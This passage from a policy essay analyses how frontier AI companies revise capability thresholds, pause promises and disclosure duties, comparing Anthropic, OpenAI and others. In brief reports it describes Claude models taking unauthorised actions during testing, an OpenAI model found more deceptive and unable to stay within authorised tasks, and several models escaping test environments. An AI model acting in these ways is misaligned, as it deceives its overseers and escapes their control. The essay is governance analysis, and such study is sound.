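Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. The framework recommends security levels for the model's weights but does not promise them unconditionally. All three companies follow the bare rule in some form, but differ in how much of the mapping they will commit to unilaterally.

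### Emptying the rule by moving its trigger

A company can get around a permanent rule without amending it. If the company redefines the capability threshold so that its next model does not reach it, the duty to strengthen safeguards stays in the document but does not apply to that model. It can also delete a category of danger, as Anthropic did with radiological and nuclear weapons in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

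Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the best case to study, because the company has changed it repeatedly. Version 2.1 had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

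Version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had previously used that measure for the upper level. A model that could replace a junior researcher but not double the pace of progress therefore no longer crossed any threshold.

The change also removed Anthropic's promise to make an "affirmative case" at the old, lower threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The nearest replacement is the "strong argument" in the recommendations for the industry, which applies only at the higher threshold. As GovAI notes, Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, and Anthropic publishes those whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that a risk is high and still defend going ahead, whereas in an affirmative case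 it had to explain how it had made the risk acceptable.

In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold in version 3.1. It called the changes in that version mostly clarifications, while acknowledging that this one had some substance. It reworded the threshold again in July, in version 3.4. A company can now cross it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires three things:

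1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
2. Automated research could plausibly account for much of that doubling.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

To "double the rate" of progress is to make two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. These gains compound, so two years of progress multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, and doubling the rate takes an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would ordinarily take three years. Anthropic also warns that doubling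 researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also settled a disputed case by deciding that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays steady or slows. For example, a chip shortage might cut progress without AI tools from ninefold a year to threefold, while the tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, since ninefold progress is two threefold gains in a year (3 × 3 = 9), but the company would see only its usual pace.

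Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may most likely continue at about the same pace as before. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is coherent, but the example also shows a risk. If the shortage ended and the tools still doubled the rate, progress would jump from ninefold to 81-fold a year. The company would cross the threshold in one step and might have little time to prepare. A careful company could act sooner, because the test covers acceleration it expects as well as what it has already seen. The old, lower level would have given an earlier warning without relying on a forecast. Anthropic itself says it may be sensible to add thresholds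 that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements.

A suspicious reader would see a pattern in these changes, since Anthropic first dropped the level that a model would reach soonest, then ruled out a case in which AI might already be transforming its research. Crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable", which triggers an external review if Anthropic has heavily redacted its Risk Report. It can also trigger Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development, which apply if the company has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, although it is the company that would face the review or delay.

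There is also evidence for a more charitable reading. Anthropic published and explained its ruling on steady progress, when it could have applied the same interpretation privately. The test about replacing researchers can also be met without any acceleration. And the company has taken some precautions that the threshold did not require. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Dario Amodei warned in November that AI could be nearing recursive self-improvement, and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

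The charitable interpretation seems more plausible for the July ruling than for the removal of the lower level, which eliminated a promise as well as an awkward definition. But a drafter doesn't need to determine the company's motive, because a good permanent clause would allow corrections to a bad threshold while making it hard to escape a sound one.

### OpenAI's rewrite while Astra was at the threshold

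OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework while Astra was at a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after first warning about the model, on 7 August 2026, the company slowed its development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days later. It wants the new text to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and to reflect the capabilities of future models.

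OpenAI judged Astra under its existing framework, without waiting for new wording. That framework treats a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

In tests led by experts, OpenAI found that Astra could escape a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra was Critical.

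By then OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its research systems, and on 28 August it had restarted a large training run it had been holding back. It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. In this case the link between capability and safeguards changed what the company did, and the old threshold still applied to Astra despite the announced rewrite.

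OpenAI also had a good reason to revise the document. Critical is its highest level, so a successor with far greater cyber abilities would be in the same category as Astra, and the mapping would not require stronger safeguards. The bare rule would still apply, but it would have no practical effect without a new threshold or standard.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will strengthen or weaken the link between capability and safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. If the new framework follows this pattern, it will matter whether more dangerous models still need stronger safeguards within each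 stage.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would still have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. This amounts to a fixed rule with movable thresholds, which is roughly the right division for a permanent core.

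### Stopping a company from moving the trigger

One remedy is to ban a company from loosening a threshold that a model is about to cross. The ban could start when the company can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, which OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests is workable. The company would be most tempted to move the threshold at that point.

The ban has three weaknesses. A company could loosen the threshold a few months earlier, when only its own staff know what the next model will be able to do. The ban would also give those staff another reason to insist that they can rule out a crossing. And people would argue about which changes count as loosening.

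A revision loosens the threshold if there is any situation in which the old wording requires stronger safeguards and the new wording doesn't. Version 3.0 did this, because it dropped the requirement for a model that could only replace a junior researcher. The July ruling is harder to classify, because Anthropic could argue that the old wording never required stronger safeguards for steady progress. A revision can also add the requirement in some situations while removing it in others.

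A better remedy is to keep the old trigger in force until someone independent has reviewed the new one. During the review, the company would have to strengthen safeguards whenever either the old or the new trigger is met. A stricter threshold would therefore take effect immediately and a looser one only after the review, without anyone having to decide which kind of change the revision was.

Under this rule, Anthropic could still have published version 3.0 in February 2026. But if a model had reached the old, lower level before a reviewer accepted the change, the company would have had to make the affirmative case. In July, a reviewer could have accepted that steady progress was not recursive self-improvement and asked for an intermediate threshold in case progress suddenly jumped.

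The rule must preserve both the old capability threshold and the safeguards it required. Otherwise a company could keep the threshold but replace a required safeguard with a goal or a report. Version 3.0 changed both thresholds and required safeguards, so a reviewer who checked only the definition of the threshold would have missed the changes to the safeguards.

Anthropic already has some of the procedures this would require. When an outside party reviews a Risk Report, the LTBT approves the choice of reviewer, who must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. The company asks for comments within 30 days. A similar process for changing thresholds would need a deadline and a substitute reviewer to keep the company from getting its way by stalling and an absent reviewer from blocking a sensible change indefinitely.

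With those additions, the review rule does well on the five tests. It remains useful whichever thresholds prove right, the pressure to evade it is predictable, and it does not depend on rivals. Outsiders can see whether a review took place. If the old threshold was badly chosen, the company must keep it for only a few more weeks or months. The review rule should therefore be permanent along with the bare rule. Without it, a company could keep the bare rule and redefine the threshold whenever a model came close to it.

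Neither remedy helps if the company leaves the wording alone but tests its models badly, because a trigger works only if capable people look for evidence that a model has reached it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

A trigger set by law could provide a backstop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, which a company can't change by editing its own policy. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computing power and might stay below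 the legal threshold.

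## Making a promise to pause permanent

Anthropic has already made a promise to pause and then withdrawn it. In the first version of its RSP, in September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. By scaling it meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. The promise lasted, with changes, for two years and five months. Anyone who wants to make a similar promise permanent has to answer the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping it.

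### The promise of 2023

Anthropic planned to test its models during training each time their "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. It also planned to test them every three months to catch later improvements. The company aimed to flag models before they became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next one and still be short of the danger point.

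If a model set off the alarm and Anthropic did not yet have the security to store it safely, the company would stop training and investigate. What it did next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, staff would write a better one, update the policy and resume training.
- If the model was close to the next level of danger, training would stay on hold until Anthropic had defined that level and put the matching security in place.
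- If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its partners would keep their access to existing models during the pause. The financial promise was sensible, since a company is unlikely to pause if it would run out of money by doing so.

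In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat a model as less dangerous because other companies sold similar ones. But it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

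### How the escape clause grew

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pause but added steps before it. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for any new model at least as capable as one whose security was not yet good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these measures only rarely.

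The escape clause changed much more. Anthropic now said that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

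So a careless competitor could now give Anthropic grounds to abandon its promise to pause, when previously it would have taken something like a rogue state. Anthropic had also accepted an argument it rejected in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

In both versions, Anthropic attached the escape clause to its procedure for changing the policy, so it would have escaped the promise by amending it with its board's approval. A ban on amendment would have made both escape clauses unusable. A drafter who wants an emergency exception to an unamendable promise has to write it into the promise itself, which makes the exception's wording unamendable too.

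### Three commitments about competitors

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause on 24 February 2026. In an appendix to the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it made three narrower commitments, each of which depends on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, a term that now means models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
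|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
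| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first two commitments cover a company that is far ahead of its rivals and one whose rivals are careful. Neither covers a company whose rivals are close and careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

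Five weeks later, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company remained free to hold back models in other circumstances, and "would strongly consider pausing" to make them safer. The addition rules out the reading that Anthropic would pause only in the listed cases, but it creates no obligation, because any company may stop work whenever it likes.

The new commitments were soon tested. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and the first commitment covers models that the company "will imminently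 develop".

Even so, crossing the threshold, the most important in Anthropic's policy, probably did not oblige the company to delay anything. The first commitment would have applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that nobody else was close, which is hard to imagine while OpenAI is releasing models of comparable strength. The second required strong evidence that all its close competitors had their risks under control, but several companies' models had escaped their test environments that summer.

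### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace. This also applies to Dario Amodei's more recent position. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition leaves much to the company's beliefs, which matters to anyone drafting a promise to pause.

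Anthropic gave two further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had expected that when models reached capability thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A pause based on evidence like this would have persuaded few people outside the company.

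Anthropic's other reason for dropping its promise to pause was that some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It could have kept the promise by defining those safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This is a fair argument against making a pause promise permanent, since a company that cannot remove the promise has a strong incentive to weaken the standards that trigger it.

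The promise may also have made Anthropic less willing to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, a pressure that Karnofsky described and GovAI calls a perverse incentive. In November 2026, once crossing the threshold no longer meant a general duty to pause, Anthropic announced that it had crossed it, based on a forecast and without waiting for proof from a finished model. This is weak evidence for the effect, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had legal reasons to be frank with investors, and nobody knows what it would have announced under the old policy.

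### The case against

Critics of the change reply that a promise is only useful when it is hard to keep, so a company that withdraws its promise as that point approaches never really made one. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. Instead it set out in detail when training would stop and what would have to happen before it resumed.

When Anthropic dropped the promise, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved on, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A defender can call the timing honest, because the company told everyone before they needed to rely on the promise. A critic can answer that a company will always find it easiest to drop a promise just before it binds. I expect a permanent clause to be most useful at that moment, provided the clause is worth keeping.

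*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also argues that the company lost a credible way to show it took the risks seriously, which was to actually pause. GovAI says a pause might also have pushed governments and other companies to act together. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead would not have the same effect. GovAI adds that if collective action is the central problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it was in early 2026.

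GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic removed its promise, OpenAI had already adopted a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals' releases. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

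This escape clause is narrower than Anthropic's from 2024, because it applies only after a rival has released something, and the public will hear about it. OpenAI can still invoke it on its own judgment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back its Astra model until it judged the safeguards sufficient, which does not suggest that it took Anthropic's change as permission to stop delaying models.

GovAI's overall verdict was mixed. Its two reviewers began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compared three things Anthropic could have done on reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards:

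1. It could pause and fall behind.
2. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks.

They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they thought the company could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also noted that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unilateral commitments.

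This comparison is persuasive if the only choices are an unlimited pause and no pause. But a company could also promise to pause for a fixed time or until some public event happens. It would then lose much less than with an unlimited pause if a rival kept going. Anthropic does not seem to have discussed these options when it dropped the promise.

### Pauses that nobody had promised

Within seven months of removing its promise to pause, Anthropic had paused more visibly than it did while the promise was in force. The first pause followed incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria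 before returning to its previous work.

OpenAI made a similar choice later that month. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

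On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, explains that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, though news reports often described the change as a delayed release. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 extra employees from building models to safety and security work.

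*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the same essay's description of two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

These decisions weaken one argument for a binding promise, that companies never slow down unless forced to. They also show that short delays can be affordable. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what a pause costs, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but it does suggest that the six-week pause did not frighten investors.

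We have much less evidence about whether a company would stop when it mattered most. We see only the pauses that leaders chose to make, not the occasions when they should have paused and decided against it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also slowing down during the same few months, after their leaders had publicly agreed that the industry should slow. Slowing down is easier for a company when its closest competitor is doing the same. In each case, the company chose the start date, the length and the conditions for resuming, and could have changed any of them.

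Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) in September. He called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. If he is right, there is a reason to bind the company for the times it would otherwise do the wrong thing, and little reason to worry that the promise would restrict it when it would do the right thing anyway.

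Anthropic may soon make its approach less improvised. The Next Web recounts that in June 2026 the company published a paper calling for the leading developers to slow down together, but did not propose to pause alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October it set a January 2027 deadline for publishing a framework on the pace of AI development, and that it will explain why if it decides not to publish one. Nobody outside the company yet knows whether the framework would include a promise to stop development.

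Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than what Anthropic has adopted. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. He would also consider a law letting a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted. The company that stands to lose from a pause would then no longer decide whether to stop.

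### One rival, three months behind

The word "pause" covers several different clauses. To compare them, suppose a company discovers that its new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The company needs six months to build the required safeguards. A rival with weaker safeguards will have an equally capable model in three months and will release it immediately.

#### An unconditional pause

Under the simplest clause, the company stops training and releasing such models until the safeguards are ready. To see what this achieves, let m be the expected harm per month from people misusing the company's model with its present safeguards. Let a be the expected harm per month from the model's own unauthorised actions. People who want to misuse AI will probably choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so after month three they would use the rival's model whatever the company did. Let F be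 the harm that follows, later on, from the careful company losing its lead. A six-month pause is worthwhile if:

3m + 6a > F

The first three months of the pause prevent harm of 3m + 3a and end with the two companies level. The second three months prevent only 3a and leave the careful company three months behind. This second half prevents very little harm if misuse is the main danger, but much more if the main danger is that the model will act on its own, because two such models are more dangerous than one.

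If the safeguards took only two months, the pause would prevent harm of 2m + 2a, and the company would still be a month ahead when it resumed. So an unconditional pause works well when safeguards take less time than the rival needs to catch up. A company adopting a permanent clause can't know how long the safeguards or the rival will take, which is a good reason to leave the unconditional promise amendable, behind a hurdle such as outside consent. The earlier formula for weighing bad removals against good ones also supports this.

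People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may object that F is small, because a careful company's lead is worth little if nobody knows how to build these systems safely. They could be right, but their argument is a reason for the whole industry to stop, which a clause in one company's policy can't achieve.

#### A pause that depends on rivals

Conditional clauses can have very different effects in the same scenario. The table shows this for four clauses that companies have adopted, assuming that the company's rules would otherwise require it to wait for the safeguards.

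| Clause | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause for all six months, since a careless competitor alone is not an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause at first, but the company could argue at once that the rival is about to cross the threshold, and lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep the requirements until the rival releases its model in month three, then adjust them only if the other conditions hold |
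| Anthropic, February 2026 onwards | No delay, because the rival is too close for the first commitment and too careless for the second |

The main lesson for drafters is to make the condition for resuming a public event, such as a rival's release of a model, because only the rival's staff know when it is about to cross a threshold. A company that may resume based on its own forecast of a rival's progress has a reason to make an alarming forecast. The clause should also start with a duty to pause and let the event end that duty, because a duty that begins only once the company has strong evidence about its rivals may never begin.

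Even a well-drafted condition is hard to make permanent. Suppose a clause lets a company end its pause when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Someone has to decide which models are comparable and which safeguards are weaker, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose enough about their systems for outsiders to check. The rival might also release its model to only a few hundred selected customers, and the drafter may not have considered whether that counts as a release. A company could reasonably adopt this clause for a year or two, but it should be able to correct the wording later.

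#### A short automatic stop

A third clause would stop training and release for a fixed period, such as 30 days, whenever the required safeguards are missing and the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The stop would lapse unless someone renewed it. Staff could still test the model and build safeguards during the stop.

In the scenario, the company gives up one month of its three-month lead and prevents harm of m + a. At the end of the month, it knows more about its model and its rival. If the safeguards are going better than expected, it can renew the stop and still finish ahead. If not, it can resume with a two-month lead.

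A false alarm would delay the company by only a month, so this clause is much safer to entrench than an open-ended pause. The stop also begins automatically, so no executive has to make an unpopular decision under pressure. The delays Anthropic chose in 2026 suggest that a month is bearable. The company could keep the power to lengthen the period but not to shorten it.

The weakness of a stop that expires automatically is that often nobody will renew it. In the scenario, the company might do nothing useful for 30 days and then release the model with the same inadequate safeguards. It could also schedule the stop for a month when it had no training planned. A good clause would reduce both problems by starting the 30 days only when work would otherwise have continued, and by setting criteria for what staff must do during the stop, like those Anthropic gave its reassigned teams. Someone other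 than the executives who want to release the model should have the power to renew the stop.

Outsiders also need a way to check that training has stopped. They can see when a release is delayed, but a training run leaves few public traces. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access". If such evaluators could see what the company's computers are running and were free to report a breach, a permanent stop would be much more believable.

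#### A duty to declare

The last clause only requires the company to announce that it is proceeding despite the high risk. In the scenario, the company states publicly that its model has crossed the threshold, that the safeguards are six months away, and that it is going ahead because a rival is close behind. The company keeps its full lead, and the harm from its model continues.

Anthropic already has part of this duty. In version 3.0, it promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks that others create. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must get approval from its board and the LTBT, and explain what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

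A permanent version would need an earlier deadline for the declaration. A declaration is most useful before the company goes ahead, while employees, customers and governments can still try to persuade it not to. In the scenario, a regular Risk Report might arrive after the rival had caught up, and Anthropic has 30 days to discuss an important internal model after finding that it needs to be covered.

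The duty should also depend on facts as far as possible. If it applies only when executives believe the risk is "high", they will feel pressure to believe it is moderate, which is a milder form of the problem the old pause promise created. A better trigger is that a model has crossed a published threshold and a listed safeguard isn't in place. The company would then have to publish a statement even if its leaders thought the risk was acceptable, and could use the statement to explain why.

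Public declarations might become routine, as warnings on cigarette packets did, and GovAI reasonably doubts whether a worrying report would prompt anyone to act. But the company loses almost nothing by promising to make these declarations, and the promise makes sense whatever its rivals do. Few discoveries about AI risk would justify dropping either this promise or the duty to disclose revisions.

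#### Which clauses could be permanent

| Clause | Result in the scenario | How far to entrench it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | Six months' delay, and the company ends up three months behind | Behind a hurdle |
| Pause conditional on rivals | Anything from no delay to six months, depending on the wording | Open to correction, with notice |
| Short automatic stop | One month's delay, and two months of the lead remain | Permanent, with a fixed minimum length |
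| Duty to declare | No delay, but the public knows that the company is going ahead and why | Permanent |

The 30-day stop and the duty to declare work better together. During the stop, the company would have to publish which safeguards are missing and whether it intends to go ahead. If the stop lapsed before the safeguards were finished, the company could resume, but its employees and the government would have had a chance to object. Anyone inside the company who wanted to renew the stop could also cite the published account of the risk.

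## Making the duty to publish and explain changes permanent

A company that must declare when it goes ahead without a required safeguard can avoid the declaration by deleting the safeguard requirement. A duty to publish and explain changes makes the deletion hard to hide. But publishing a change can mean anything from uploading a new file to announcing what the company plans to delete, and why, a month in advance, so a drafter has to choose how much of this to make permanent.

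### The five parts of the duty

In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, to record the differences in a change log, and to keep the current version on its website. The table compares these promises with what the company does and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

| Part of the duty | Anthropic's promise | Anthropic's practice | SB 53 |
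|---|---|---|---|
| New text | On or before the effective date | Published all nine versions | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Marked-up comparison with the old text | A change log only | For five of eight revisions | Not required |
| Reasons | None promised | Usually, but at very different lengths | A justification for each material change |
| Notice before the change takes effect | None promised | No fixed period | Not required |
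| Archive of past versions | Current version only | Every version since 2023 | Not required |

Anthropic does more than it promises. But it could stop publishing comparisons or take down its old versions tomorrow without breaking its policy.

Marked-up comparisons, or redlines, are useful because a company's own summary can mislead people, even unintentionally. When Anthropic released version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, it wrote on its website that neither of the two main updates significantly changed the policy's substance. But in the change log, it wrote that one of them, the new wording of the threshold for automated research, involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic published a redline of that version, so readers can decide which description is fairer.

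Anthropic published no redline for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, two of which were its biggest revisions. A redline of version 3.0 would not have helped much, because Anthropic rewrote the whole document and almost every line would have been marked as new. After a rewrite, readers need a list of the old commitments that shows whether the company kept, moved, weakened or dropped each one. Louis Zhu did roughly this for frameworks written by others, so a company should be able to do it for its own. For version 3.0, the commitments listed as dropped would have included the general promise to pause, the lower threshold for automated research and the nuclear weapons category.

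The reasons Anthropic gives for its changes vary more than its comparisons. In version 2.2, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision, but gave an argument that readers could test. It argued that the weapons threats it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. For version 3.0, the change log contains only two sentences and a link. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length in its announcement, but someone who has only the policy won't find the reasons.

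Anthropic gave its most candid explanation with version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. The new policy allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and no longer required the sixfold margin. A critic could say that Anthropic had loosened the rules it found hard to keep, while the company said that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing. People could debate this only because Anthropic had published both the failures and the changes.

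Keeping an archive is the part of the duty that takes the least effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target dates of safety goals that the company has finished or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported reaching it in October, three months early. Readers can check that result against the goal as it was first written.

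### What other developers do

By early December, OpenAI had given the public more than three months' notice of its new Preparedness Framework but had apparently not released the text, whereas Anthropic publishes the text but promises no notice. People need both to object to a particular deletion before it takes effect. OpenAI has also promised to publicly announce any decision to loosen its requirements because of a rival's release, so it has accepted part of the duty to publish and explain changes where that duty matters most.

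The best source for a wider comparison that also covers Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is a study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, along with the passages behind it, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

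Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |
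| All areas | 51% | 18% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes transparency as well as audits, board oversight and decision-making. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while researchers are still working out how to analyse the risks of frontier AI. If so, most companies could improve their disclosure without waiting for new science. The scores measure only whether a company has written a commitment down, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

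The study also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. The researchers point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Zhu later found that companies had failed to clearly identify most of the changes that weakened their commitments, which suggests that this problem is common.

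Their results also show a limit of redlines, which mark only changes to the text. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company that promises to keep risk acceptable could later decide to accept more of it without changing the text. A duty to disclose revisions therefore works best for specific promises, and a company could escape it by making vague ones.

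### What the law already requires

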